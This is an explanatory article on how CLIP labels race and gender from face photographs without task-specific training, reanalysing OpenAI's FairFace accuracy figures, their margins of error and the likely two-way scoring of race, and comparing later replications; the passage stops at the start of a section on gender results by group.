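# How CLIP Labels Race and Gender Without Training for It, and the Limits of Inferring Demographics from Images

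## What is CLIP, and how does it label a face without being trained to?

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a neural network that OpenAI released in January 2021. It measures how well an image matches a short text. A user can therefore sort photographs by typing a list of labels, such as dogs and cats, dishes of food, or the races and genders of the people pictured. CLIP can label race and gender even though OpenAI never trained it specifically to do so.

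*Demographic inference* means guessing traits such as race, gender and age from data about a person, in this case a photograph. The practice is older than CLIP. In *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) mention marketers and social scientists who used face-analysis software to work out who was posting on social media. They also report that most commercial providers had by then stopped offering a race classifier, after incidents such as Google Photos tagging Black people as gorillas. CLIP has no separate race classifier that a company could withdraw, because users make one by typing the words, and anyone can download the model. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the page with OpenAI's *Model Card* for one version of CLIP showed about 23.7 million downloads in a single month in mid-2026. Newer systems also use parts of CLIP. For example, the image generator FLUX uses a CLIP text encoder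 to guide its pictures, as Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026) explain in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*.

### Learning from captions

Most earlier vision models learned from pictures that people had labeled by hand. ImageNet, the best-known collection, needed more than 25,000 workers to annotate 14 million images, according to OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP: Connecting text and images*. A model trained on ImageNet's usual 1,000 categories can output only those categories. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which learned instead from 400 million images gathered from the web, each with the text that already accompanied it.

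CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and the text encoder turns a sentence into an embedding with the same number of entries (512 or 768 in the common versions). Because the sizes match, we can treat the two embeddings as arrows in the same space and compare their directions. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. If every arrow has length 1, the cosine is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists.

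Before training, the similarities mean nothing. Training makes them meaningful by repeating one step many times:

1. Draw a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs at random. For CLIP, $N$ was 32,768.
2. Run all the images and all the captions through their encoders.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. This fills a table of $N \times N$ cells, over a billion of them, of which only the $N$ cells on the diagonal belong to true pairs.
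4. For each image, convert its row of similarities into probabilities, and penalise the model for any probability that falls on the wrong captions. Do the same for each caption down its column.
5. Adjust both encoders slightly so that the total penalty falls.

For image $i$, with embedding $I_i$ and true caption $T_i$, the penalty is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\,s\, I_i \cdot T_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\,s\, I_i \cdot T_j}}$$

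where $s$ is a scaling factor that the training process also adjusts, up to a cap of 100. The penalty shrinks if the image moves closer to its own caption, which raises the numerator, or further from the other 32,767, which lowers the rest of the denominator. Hence the word "contrastive". OpenAI had first tried to make a model produce the caption itself, but in small and medium-sized experiments the matching task was four to ten times more efficient. The best CLIP model then took two weeks on 256 graphics processors.

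This procedure does not single out faces. But matching a wedding photograph to its own caption among tens of thousands of others is easier if the embedding reflects whatever in a picture tends to go with words like "bride", "grandfather" or "Korean". OpenAI offers the intuition, without proof, that the model has to recognise many visual concepts and associate them with their names to solve the matching task. CLIP therefore labels faces "without training for it" in the fairly narrow sense that nobody gave it a set of faces with the right answers attached. The people who wrote the captions supplied the words, along with their habits of when to use them.

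### From typed labels to a classifier

To classify a photograph, the user first writes one caption per label. The standard template is "A photo of a {label}", though people vary it. For gender, Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation*, tried ten pairs of captions, such as "a portrait photo of a man" and "a portrait photo of a woman". The text encoder turns each caption into an embedding, the image encoder does the same for the photograph, and the program computes the cosine similarity between the photograph and each caption. It then multiplies the similarities by 100 and applies a function called softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If $c_k$ is the cosine similarity for label $k$, its share is

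$$p_k = \frac{e^{100\,c_k}}{\sum_j e^{100\,c_j}}$$

and the label with the largest share is the answer. The factor of 100 is the scaling factor from training: OpenAI's *CLIP* code repository describes the model's scores as cosine similarities "times 100". Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, an audit of later CLIP-type models, use the same formula.

Suppose a photograph has similarities of 0.27, 0.26 and 0.24 with three captions.

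| Label | Cosine similarity | Times 100 | Exponential, relative to label A | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.27 | 27 | 1.00 | 71% |
| B | 0.26 | 26 | 0.37 | 26% |
| C | 0.24 | 24 | 0.05 | 4% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) A looks like a fairly confident choice, but its lead comes from a gap of 0.01 between two cosines. Without the multiplication by 100, the same three similarities would give shares of about 34%, 33% and 33%. The label would still be A, because the scaling and the softmax change how decisive the result looks but not which score is highest.

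CLIP's similarities are small even for good captions, so 0.27 is not necessarily a poor match, although the scale runs up to 1. Birhane and colleagues note that the makers of LAION-400M, a large public collection of captioned images, used CLIP to decide which image-caption pairs to keep, requiring a similarity of at least 0.3 for one version of the model and 0.28 for another. Differences between competing labels are even smaller. In the repository's example, the labels "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat" receive 99.3%, 0.4% and 0.3%. The formula implies that the top two cosines differ by only about 0.055.

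The percentages also depend on which labels the user supplies. If the user deletes label A from the example and runs the same photograph again, B rises from 26% to 88% because its closest competitor is gone. B's similarity to the photograph is still 0.26. The 88% is therefore B's score relative to the other labels the user chose, not the probability that the person belongs to category B.

The procedure also cannot abstain. Radford and colleagues note as a limitation that CLIP can choose only from the concepts in the list. Given an image of a teapot and the captions "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", it returns one of the two, because one cosine similarity will be larger. With two labels, Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues subtract the similarity to the "female" caption from the similarity to the "male" caption and call the face male if the result is above zero. A face that scores close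 to zero still gets a label. The user could add a caption for "unclear", but it would be scored like any other caption, by comparing its embedding with the image's.

### Zero-shot use and the linear probe

Sorting images using only typed labels is called *zero-shot classification* because the user supplies no training examples for the task. Another common way to use CLIP is a *linear probe*, and reports of CLIP's accuracy often mix the two. In a linear probe, a researcher runs labeled photographs through the image encoder and trains a simple classifier (typically logistic regression) on the resulting embeddings. This leaves the image encoder unchanged and doesn't use the text encoder.

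Zero-shot classification and a linear probe use similar calculations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the image embedding by a weight and adds up the results. Cosine similarity does the same with the numbers of the caption's embedding as the weights, so writing a caption amounts to writing a linear classifier. In zero-shot use, the weights come from the meaning that the text encoder has learned for the caption's words, while a probe's weights are learned from examples of the distinction the researcher wants to draw.

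How much this matters depends on the task. On ImageNet, OpenAI found that fitting a linear classifier raised CLIP's accuracy by almost 10%, though the gain disappeared on average across seven other datasets that test robustness. For gender, Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues compared the methods on 11,299 frontal photographs from Adience, a set of smartphone pictures from Flickr. With whole faces, the best version of CLIP was almost as accurate with typed labels (95.54%) as with a linear classifier trained on its image embeddings (95.77%).

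When the researchers cropped the photographs to the eyes, the typed labels were right for 98.8% of the men but only 54.9% of the women. The women's scores had shifted toward the "male" side of zero, so the rule labelled nearly half of the women male. The researchers then kept the same captions but used labelled photographs to find a better cut-off. Accuracy rose to 87.6% for women and fell to 82.5% for men, which made 85.3% overall. A classifier trained on the image embeddings did hardly better, at 85.9%. Most of the information that separates the two groups was already in the embeddings, but the captions had put the boundary in the wrong place.

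A probe measures how much information CLIP's image embeddings contain, while a zero-shot test measures the results a user gets by typing labels. Readers need to check which test a published figure comes from. For instance, the race and gender accuracies on OpenAI's model card match the paper's linear-probe results, not its zero-shot results.

### Why testers combine race and gender

An average can hide a great deal, and the study that made this plain came three years before CLIP. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, whose makers had built them to tell men from women. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so the researchers assembled their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist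 settled each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, which they divided into lighter and darker halves. In the spring of 2017 the programs made these errors:

| Share misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Darker-skinned people | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
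| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's program was nearly 94% accurate overall, but it misclassified one in five darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. Splitting the results by only one attribute can still hide such differences. Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% for darker-skinned people, but almost all of those errors were on women, and the program did better on darker-skinned men than on any other group. Across the three programs, darker-skinned women made up 21% of the test set and 61% to 72% of the errors.

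People who share a combination of attributes, such as Black women, form an *intersectional group*. To check whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments could explain the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were of comparable quality and skin types varied most. The pattern held, and everyone Microsoft's program misclassified there was a darker-skinned woman. The researchers did not conclude that skin colour itself was the cause, because darker skin might go together with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the programs' training data.

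### FairFace, the usual test set

Testing combinations of race and gender requires many faces in every group, and 1,270 portraits don't provide many. OpenAI tested CLIP on FairFace, as many others have since. FairFace contains 108,501 face photographs with labels for seven races (White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino), two genders and nine age ranges.

Kärkkäinen and Joo started from the US Census Bureau's categories and altered them. They counted Latino as a race, although the census often treats it as an ethnicity, because they thought it could be judged from a face. They split up the Asian category, added a Middle Eastern one, and dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found very few pictures of them. They considered using skin colour instead of race, but decided against it because it changes with the lighting and does not separate,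 for example, East Asian from White faces. Buolamwini and Gebru had used skin colour because racial categories differ from country to country and people within one category can look very different.

Most of the photographs come from a public collection of 100 million Flickr items called YFCC100M. The researchers first sampled 7,125 faces at random to estimate each country's racial make-up, then used those estimates to adjust how many pictures to draw from each country. Once they had enough White faces, they stopped sampling from the United States and Europe.

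The labels come from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Three workers judged each face. If at least two agreed, their answer became the label. If all three differed, the face went to three new workers, and if those disagreed as well, the researchers discarded it. They then trained a model on these labels, ran it over the whole set, and rechecked by hand every face where the model and the workers disagreed. This recheck would have missed any mistake that the workers and the model shared.

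The labels therefore record the race and gender that observers perceived, and Kärkkäinen and Joo acknowledge the annotators' subjectivity as a possible drawback. The set also leans towards easy cases, because it excludes faces that six workers could not agree on. Accuracy on FairFace means agreement with these labels, on faces that people could mostly agree about.

Researchers usually measure accuracy on FairFace's validation set, which has 10,954 images according to *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025), a paper that re-examines a method for making CLIP fairer. Seven races and two genders make fourteen intersectional groups, averaging about 780 faces each, so a difference of one percentage point between two groups represents about eight faces. OpenAI's model card lists YFCC100M among the sources of CLIP's training data, and FairFace drew most of its photographs from the same collection.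 CLIP may therefore have been trained on some of the test images, paired with whatever text their owners had posted.

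## How accurately did CLIP label race and gender in OpenAI's own test?

OpenAI published CLIP's accuracy on race and gender in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. The company tested CLIP on FairFace zero-shot and with a linear probe fitted to FairFace's labels. For comparison, it fitted a second linear probe to an older network trained to predict hashtags on Instagram photographs. It also listed the scores Kärkkäinen and Joo had published for their own FairFace model.

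Zero-shot CLIP agreed with the crowd workers on gender for about 97% of faces, and its accuracy was not lowest for Black women. The race results are harder to interpret because OpenAI did not specify what counted as a correct answer.

### Gender accuracy in fourteen groups

The table shows the gender accuracy OpenAI reported for each group, in percent, sorted by the zero-shot result. The numbers of faces come from *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani, 2020), which counts the faces in FairFace's validation set by race and gender. The margins of error are calculated from those counts.

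| Group | Faces | Zero-shot CLIP | CLIP linear probe | Instagram linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian women | 763 | 98.3 ± 0.9 | 97.9 | 95.0 |
| Middle Eastern men | 813 | 98.3 ± 0.9 | 98.9 | 96.0 |
| Latina women | 830 | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 99.2 | 94.8 |
| Indian men | 753 | 97.7 ± 1.1 | 98.7 | 96.2 |
| Middle Eastern women | 396 | 97.5 ± 1.5 | 97.2 | 95.0 |
| Southeast Asian women | 680 | 97.2 ± 1.2 | 98.5 | 94.1 |
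| Latino men | 793 | 97.2 ± 1.1 | 96.5 | 93.1 |
| Black women | 757 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 97.9 | 90.1 |
| East Asian men | 777 | 96.8 ± 1.2 | 96.9 | 93.4 |
| White men | 1,122 | 96.4 ± 1.1 | 96.4 | 94.8 |
| East Asian women | 773 | 96.4 ± 1.3 | 97.3 | 94.3 |
| Black men | 799 | 96.3 ± 1.3 | 96.9 | 92.5 |
| Southeast Asian men | 735 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 96.2 | 92.7 |
| White women | 963 | 95.3 ± 1.3 | 96.7 | 91.4 |

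If OpenAI used all 10,954 faces, zero-shot CLIP disagreed with the gender label on roughly 340 of them. Its accuracy was almost the same for men (96.9%) and women (97.0%). It was lowest for White women, at 95.3%, and highest for Indian women and Middle Eastern men, both at 98.3%. Accuracy for Black women was 97.1%, slightly above the average. In 2017, by contrast, Buolamwini and Gebru had found that commercial programs made by far the most errors on darker-skinned women.

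### Which differences are larger than chance?

OpenAI gave no margins of error for these figures, but we can estimate them. If a model is right on a share $p$ of $n$ faces, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For Black women, $p$ is 0.971 and $n$ is 757, which gives a margin of 1.2 percentage points. CLIP's accuracy on a much larger collection of similar faces would plausibly be between 95.9% and 98.3%.

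OpenAI's accuracy tables do not state the number of faces, so that number is an inference. A linear probe needs a test on faces that the researchers did not use to fit it, which suggests that they used the validation set. A separate experiment, in which OpenAI added crime-related and animal labels to the list, also suggests this. OpenAI used 10,000 FairFace images in that experiment, and the interval it reported for Black faces implies that about 1,300 or 1,400 of them were Black. A sample of 10,000 images from the validation set would contain about 1,400 Black faces.

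The margins of error run from 0.9 to 1.5 points and are close to 1.2 for most groups. The margin on a difference between two groups is larger because both scores are uncertain. For two groups with margins of 1.2 points, it is about 1.7. The gap between Indian women and White women is 3.0 points, which exceeds its margin of 1.6. Black women scored 0.8 points higher than Black men, which is well within the margin, and 1.8 points higher than White women, which is about equal to the margin.

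Of the 91 possible pairs among the fourteen groups, only 15 to 18 differ in accuracy by the usual 95% standard, depending on the version of the formula, and four or five would differ by luck even if CLIP were equally accurate for everyone. Picking out the highest and lowest scores after seeing the results also exaggerates the gap between them. Testing all fourteen groups at once is fairer. If CLIP's true accuracy were the same for every group, scores this uneven would occur only about four times in a thousand (by a chi-squared test on the approximate error counts). Some of the differences are therefore probably real, but the table isn't precise enough to rank the groups exactly.

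Combining the non-White groups makes the comparison more reliable. Zero-shot CLIP labeled gender correctly for 95.9% of White faces and 97.2% of all other faces, a gap of 1.3 percentage points with a margin of error of 0.9. CLIP therefore probably did slightly worse on White faces in this test.

These margins account for chance in which faces were sampled, but not for mistakes in the labels, which matter more when a model makes few errors. CLIP disagreed with the label for about 22 of the 757 Black women. If the crowd workers had mislabeled eight of those women, CLIP's real accuracy for the group would be about one percentage point higher.

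Age could also account for some of the differences. On three outside collections of photographs, Kärkkäinen and Joo's own model identified gender correctly for 83.3% of children under ten and 97.5% of people aged 30 to 49. Children aged nine or under make up 14% of the validation set (1,555 faces), according to AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues (2024) in *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition*. If CLIP has the same difficulty with children, a group with more of them would score lower for that reason alone. OpenAI's tables do not break gender accuracy down by age, so the size of this effect is unknown.

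OpenAI also tested CLIP on photographs of members of Congress, and CLIP labelled every member's gender correctly. OpenAI suggested that this was because the photographs were clear and centred on the person, unlike many in FairFace.

### The Instagram probe and other networks

The Instagram probe's accuracy varied much more between groups on the same test. It ranged from 90.1% for Black women to 96.2% for Indian men, a spread of 6.1 points, about twice the 3.0 points for zero-shot CLIP. The probe mislabelled about 75 of the 757 Black women and zero-shot CLIP about 22, even though OpenAI had fitted the probe to FairFace's labels and had given zero-shot CLIP no examples. White women were the probe's second-worst group, at 91.4%. The 1.3-point gap between them and Black women is within the margin of error, so it would be safer to say that the probe was weak on both groups.

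CLIP labeled the gender of Black women in FairFace much more accurately than five other networks did, and neither easy photographs nor balanced training data can explain the difference. Krishnan and colleagues took five networks that other researchers had already trained on large image collections, trained them further on FairFace's gender labels, and tested them on the same validation set. Most reached about 91% accuracy overall. All five did worst on Black women, with an average accuracy of 74.9%, although the training data contained almost equal numbers of Black women and Black men.

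CLIP's training data may have included some of the test photographs, which could have given it an advantage. The published tables don't show how much this helped, or whether it helped some groups more than others.

Some of the results seem to come from the faces rather than from any particular model. Middle Eastern men were also the easiest group for the networks that Krishnan and colleagues tested, and for Kärkkäinen and Joo's model on outside photographs, where it scored 99.1%. But the highest- and lowest-scoring groups both changed with the method. With the linear probe, CLIP scored lowest on Southeast Asian men (96.2%) and highest on Latina women (99.2%), though the spread was again 3.0 points.

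### Race: 58.3% and 91.3%

OpenAI did not publish race accuracy for each of the seven races. It gave one figure for White faces and another for the remaining six groups together:

| Model | White faces | Non-White faces |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace's own model | 93.7% | 75.4% |
| CLIP linear probe | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 58.3% | 91.3% |
| Instagram linear probe | 90.8% | 87.2% |

Zero-shot CLIP mislabeled the race of about 870 of the 2,085 White faces. Sampling error cannot explain the 33-point gap in accuracy between White faces and the others, since the margins of error are about 2 points for White faces and 0.6 for the others.

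The linear probe nearly eliminates the gap. Replacing typed labels with a fitted classifier raised CLIP's accuracy by 35 points on White faces and by 1.5 points on the rest. CLIP's image embeddings therefore contain most of the information needed to identify the faces that crowd workers called White, but classifying with typed labels uses that information poorly. Typed labels had the same weakness in Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues' test on cropped photographs of women's eyes.

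### What counted as the correct race?

Suppose a crowd worker labelled a woman Indian and CLIP labels her Latino. CLIP is wrong if the task is to name her race from FairFace's list of seven, but right if the task is only to separate White from non-White faces. The meaning of the 91.3% figure therefore depends on which task it measures.

Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022) adopt the stricter reading in *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*. They describe 91.3% as the share of people in the six non-White groups whom CLIP matched to their own FairFace label. This is a natural way to read a table headed "Race", and it has some support in OpenAI's model card, which says the company used race categories "as they are constructed in the Fairface dataset". FairFace has seven race categories.

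In a footnote to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, OpenAI writes that the FairFace model "uses binary classes for race", meaning White and non-White, and calls this a challenge for the comparison. Taken literally, this would mean that FairFace's model had an easier task than CLIP. But the footnote does not match the FairFace paper. Kärkkäinen and Joo reported results for White and non-White faces in two separate tables, which may be where the idea of binary classes came from. They note under the second table that the race result used four races: White, Black, Asian and Indian.

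Because the wording is inconsistent, the numbers are better evidence. If OpenAI had required CLIP to name one of seven races, its two figures would combine to an accuracy of 85.0% over the whole validation set for zero-shot CLIP, and 92.9% for the linear probe. Other researchers have since run both tests with all seven races, and their results are far lower:

| Test on FairFace | Zero-shot CLIP | CLIP linear probe | FairFace's own model |
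|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's race figures, combined | 85.0% | 92.9% | – |
| Six races (one Asian category) | 70.7% | – | 77.7% |
| Seven races | 64.2% | 71–74% | 72% |

The zero-shot scores and those of FairFace's own model in the last two rows come from AlDahoul and colleagues. Their CLIP set-up was somewhat weaker than OpenAI's, scoring 94% on gender compared with about 97%. That gap is far too small to explain a drop from 85.0% to 64.2% on race. The best result in their seven-race comparison was 75.7%, from a newer and larger model that they had trained on FairFace. It's hard to believe that CLIP, with no such training, beat it by nine points in 2021.

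The linear-probe scores are stronger evidence because the gender and age results serve as a control. *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (2023) reports logistic regressions on the embeddings of two versions of CLIP. These scored 95% and 96% on gender, compared with 97.5% for OpenAI's probe, and 60% and 62% on age, compared with about 63%. On race they scored 71% and 74%, about 20 points below OpenAI's figure. A weaker version of CLIP or a poorly fitted probe should have lowered all three scores. Since only the race scores were far lower, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI scored race by an easier rule.

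*DataComp* (2023), a project that built training sets for CLIP-type models, also suggests this. It set out to repeat OpenAI's FairFace test and treated race as "white or non-white" to make its results comparable with earlier ones. Its two best models scored 86.4% and 76.5%, in the same range as the combined 85.0% for zero-shot CLIP. This shows how another team understood the test, but it is not direct evidence of what OpenAI did. *DataComp* also credits the two-way split to Kärkkäinen and Joo, whose own note describes four races.

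The two-way reading is much better supported, so 91.3% is most likely the share of non-White faces that CLIP placed in any non-White category. The evidence is indirect, and only OpenAI's test code or a list of CLIP's answers could settle the question.

It is also unclear which labels OpenAI used. It might have used just two captions, one for White and one for non-White. Or it might have used all seven races and counted any of the six non-White answers as correct for any non-White face. In the second case, requiring the exact race would change only the non-White figure. The 58.3% for White faces would stay the same, because a White face is correct only if CLIP answers "White". As a rough illustration, if CLIP also got 58.3% of White faces right in the test by AlDahoul and colleagues, it would have needed to name the right race for about two-thirds of the non-White faces to reach 64.2% overall,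 compared with the 91.3% that it kept out of the White category.

### How good are the race scores under the two-way reading?

Zero-shot CLIP's 91.3% accuracy on non-White faces is less impressive with only two categories, because a program that called every face non-White would score 100% on those faces and 0% on White ones. That program would score 81.0% overall, since 81% of the validation set is non-White, and zero-shot CLIP's overall accuracy of 85.0% is only four points higher. Averaging the two groups' scores with equal weight is more informative, since pure guessing then gives 50%. On this measure, zero-shot CLIP scores 74.8% and the linear probe scores 93.1%.

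Under either reading, CLIP put about 42% of White faces in other categories but only about 9% of non-White faces in the White one, the imbalance that interested Wolfe and colleagues. But under the new reading, the figures don't show that CLIP could tell the six non-White groups apart. Wolfe and colleagues used the result as a starting point for separate experiments on faces of mixed ancestry, which don't depend on how OpenAI scored its test.

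The two-way reading would weaken the comparison with FairFace's own model even more. In OpenAI's table, the CLIP probe leads that model by 17 points on non-White faces (92.8% against 75.4%), and even zero-shot CLIP leads by 16. Under that reading, FairFace's model had to choose the right race out of four, while CLIP only had to avoid the answer "White", so the scores are for different tasks.

The two figures may not cover the same faces. OpenAI's non-White group seems to include all six races, because the average of CLIP's gender scores for those six, weighted by group size, matches the 97.2% that OpenAI reports for non-White faces. Without the Latino and Middle Eastern faces, the average is 96.9%. Kärkkäinen and Joo's four-race result has no separate category for either of those two groups.

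When all the models have to choose among the same seven races, CLIP's lead disappears. FairFace's own model scores 72%, about the same as a linear probe on CLIP and nearly eight points above zero-shot CLIP. This reverses the order in OpenAI's table, though zero-shot CLIP's score is still notable for a model trained without labelled faces.

### The figures on the model card

People who download CLIP are more likely to read its model card than the paper's tables. On the card, OpenAI reports that gender accuracy was above 96% for all races, highest for Middle Eastern faces and lowest for White ones. It also gives averages of about 93% for race and 63% for age. It does not state in that passage whether the figures are zero-shot or come from a linear probe, but a comparison with the paper leaves little doubt:

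| Measure | Model card | CLIP linear probe | Zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, Middle Eastern faces | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.0% |
| Gender, White faces | 96.5% | 96.5% | 95.9% |
| Race, all faces | about 93% | 92.9% | 85.0% |
| Age, all faces | about 63% | 63.2% | 54.8% |

(The race and age figures in the last two columns combine OpenAI's separate results for White and non-White faces, weighted by the number of faces.)

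Every figure on the card matches the linear probe. OpenAI states there that gender accuracy was above 96% for all races, but zero-shot CLIP scored 95.9% on White faces. In the paper, where it was describing both methods, OpenAI wrote "above 95%". Elsewhere on the card, OpenAI mentions that it used linear probes in many of its evaluations, but it doesn't specify that the race and gender figures came from one.

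The mix-up hardly matters for gender, because the two methods differ by less than a point in the card's examples. For age, they differ by about eight points. For race, the card's average doesn't show that accuracy was only 58.3% on White faces, or that the task probably had only two categories. The sample code on the same web page is for zero-shot use. Someone who follows it with FairFace's seven races should expect an accuracy closer to the 64.2% that AlDahoul and colleagues report than to 93%.

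## Do the results hold for other models, prompts and photographs?

Later tests of CLIP-type models mostly confirm that they can identify gender on FairFace from typed labels with over 90% accuracy, but not that accuracy is nearly equal across groups. The same kind of model, trained on other data, produced gaps of up to 26 percentage points between groups. Race is still much harder to identify than gender. In a 2026 test, nine newer models had to choose among FairFace's seven races, and the best scored 69%.

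### Repeating OpenAI's gender test

Anyone who repeats OpenAI's FairFace test has to guess part of the set-up, because OpenAI gave neither the captions nor the size of the model when it described the results. Elsewhere in the paper, it named a default model, a version of its largest network, ViT-L/14, that takes images 336 pixels wide instead of 224. *CLIP FairFace Classification*, an online research note, documents an attempt with the ordinary ViT-L/14. It used fourteen captions, one for each combination of race and gender, such as "a photo of a southeast asian woman". The captions came from the public notebook of a programmer who did not know OpenAI's wording and kept them as simple as possible. The predicted gender was the one named in the caption that best matched the photograph.

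| Gender accuracy | OpenAI's paper | Repeat with ViT-L/14 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 96.7% | 93.2% | −3.5 |
| Latino | 97.5% | 95.0% | −2.5 |
| East Asian | 96.6% | 94.8% | −1.8 |
| White | 95.9% | 94.4% | −1.5 |
| Indian | 98.0% | 96.9% | −1.1 |
| Southeast Asian | 96.3% | 95.3% | −1.0 |
| Middle Eastern | 98.0% | 97.1% | −0.9 |
| Average | 97.0% | 95.1% | −1.9 |

The 1.9-point drop means about 200 more errors over the whole validation set. Errors on Black faces roughly doubled, from about 51 to 106 out of 1,556. Black faces had the lowest accuracy in the repeat, whereas White faces had the lowest in OpenAI's test. The repeat's 1.2-point gap between the two groups is within its margin of error (about 1.6 points), so it doesn't establish that CLIP is worse on Black faces than on White ones. But OpenAI's finding that White faces had the lowest accuracy evidently depends on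 details of the set-up.

The software is probably not one of those details, because the note also gives results from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of the code, and no score differs by more than 0.1 points. The captions, image size and cropping could all matter. FairFace is available with a tight crop around the face or a looser one that includes more hair, clothing and background. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) tested both crops on nine models that answer questions in text. The looser crop raised gender accuracy for eight of them, by 3 to 14 points. Cropping may affect CLIP less, but even the smallest of those gains is larger than the difference between OpenAI's result and the repeat.

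### Prompt wording and model size

Researchers word their captions differently. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, for example, used the pattern "Image of a [GENDER] person". Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues ran their ten pairs of captions through three versions of CLIP and found that the wording affected accuracy, but no pair was consistently the best for both genders and all three versions. Averaging the embeddings of the ten captions gave steadier results, though a single caption sometimes did better.

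With the averaged captions, ViT-L/14 was right for 97.6% of the men and 93.7% of the women. When the researchers moved the cut-off, as they did for the eye crops, accuracy became 95.6% for men and 96.1% for women, while overall accuracy rose only from 95.5% to 95.9%. A small shift in the boundary can therefore change which group is mislabeled more often while hardly changing overall accuracy. Changing the captions also shifts the boundary, since the captions define it.

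Captions can also include words for other visible traits. *Age, Race and Gender Prompt Ensemble*, from the same website as the repeat of OpenAI's test, combines three words for age, seven for race or ethnicity and two for gender. This gives 64 captions, from "a photo of a man" to "a photo of a young black man". For each gender, the program adds the $k$ highest similarity scores, then chooses the gender with the larger total. A photo of an elderly man may match "a photo of an old man" better than "a photo of a man", and adding several scores makes the result less dependent on any one caption.

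With a ViT-L/14 model trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned images, this method reached 96.8% on FairFace's validation set at the best $k$, which was 11. That accuracy is slightly too high if the same faces were used to choose $k$ and to measure accuracy. Comparing it with the 95.1% in the repeat also doesn't isolate the effect of the extra captions, because the two models had different training data.

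The project led to a workshop paper at CVPR, a computer vision conference. In *Scaling Laws in Zero-Shot Gender Classification Using CLIP*, Ceschini, de Oliveira Ramos and Jung (2025) tested the effects of model size and training data separately. They compared models of different sizes trained on LAION-2B, the only collection available for every size, and then compared versions of the same model trained on different collections. Larger models were slightly more accurate, and their accuracy for men and women was slightly closer. More training data improved neither result. The researchers also found that combining captions could narrow the difference in accuracy between men and women.

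Users can be less sure how much accuracy they will gain this way. In *SIBGRAPI Paper Reviews*, a page of comments on an earlier draft, one reviewer accepted a reported 4.4% gain in accuracy but objected that it was not typical. Another asked whether the training collections contained FairFace photographs, a question that is also open for OpenAI's test.

Size alone is a poor guide to a model's score when designs differ. In the test by Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues, the three versions of CLIP scored 95.5%, 94.1% and 92.2% on whole faces. The lowest-scoring version uses a ResNet, an older type of network. Its image encoder has almost twice as many parameters as that of the second-best version (167 million against 86 million). The ResNet takes larger images, so the researchers had to enlarge the photographs more, which may have lowered its score. Specialised classifiers trained on the same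 photographs reached up to 97.6% in earlier work, about two points above the best zero-shot result.

*Scaling for Fairness?* (2025) also found that more training data does not reliably reduce bias. It measured which socially loaded words and demographic labels CLIP-type models attach to faces. Larger training sets reduced some biases but introduced or amplified others.

### Changing only the training data

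*DataComp* shows how much the choice of training data can matter. The project trained models with the architecture of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and the same amount of computation, but on different image-text pairs. It ran its face tests on two of them. The "blurred" model in the tables below learned from filtered web images in which software had blurred the faces. The "mixed" model learned from web images plus four outside collections, whose faces were not blurred.

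The project tested both models on FairFace and on UTKFace, another set of face photographs with labels for age, gender and five racial categories.

| Test set | Model | Race (White or non-White) | Gender | Age (nine ranges) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | Blurred | 86.4% | 91.7% | 34.3% |
| FairFace | Mixed | 76.5% | 93.9% | 33.8% |
| UTKFace | Blurred | 86.2% | 93.8% | 39.5% |
| UTKFace | Mixed | 86.1% | 95.5% | 38.6% |

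The blurred model recognises everyday objects better than OpenAI's, scoring 79.2% on ImageNet against 75.5%. On FairFace it is worse at classifying gender, and its age accuracy is about 20 points below OpenAI's zero-shot figure. The mixed model's 76.5% accuracy for race is lower than the 81% it would have scored by labelling every face non-White.

*DataComp* suggests three possible reasons why a model trained on blurred faces can still label faces: the blurring software missed some faces, the surroundings gave clues, and skin colour remained visible.

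The gender results differ greatly by group:

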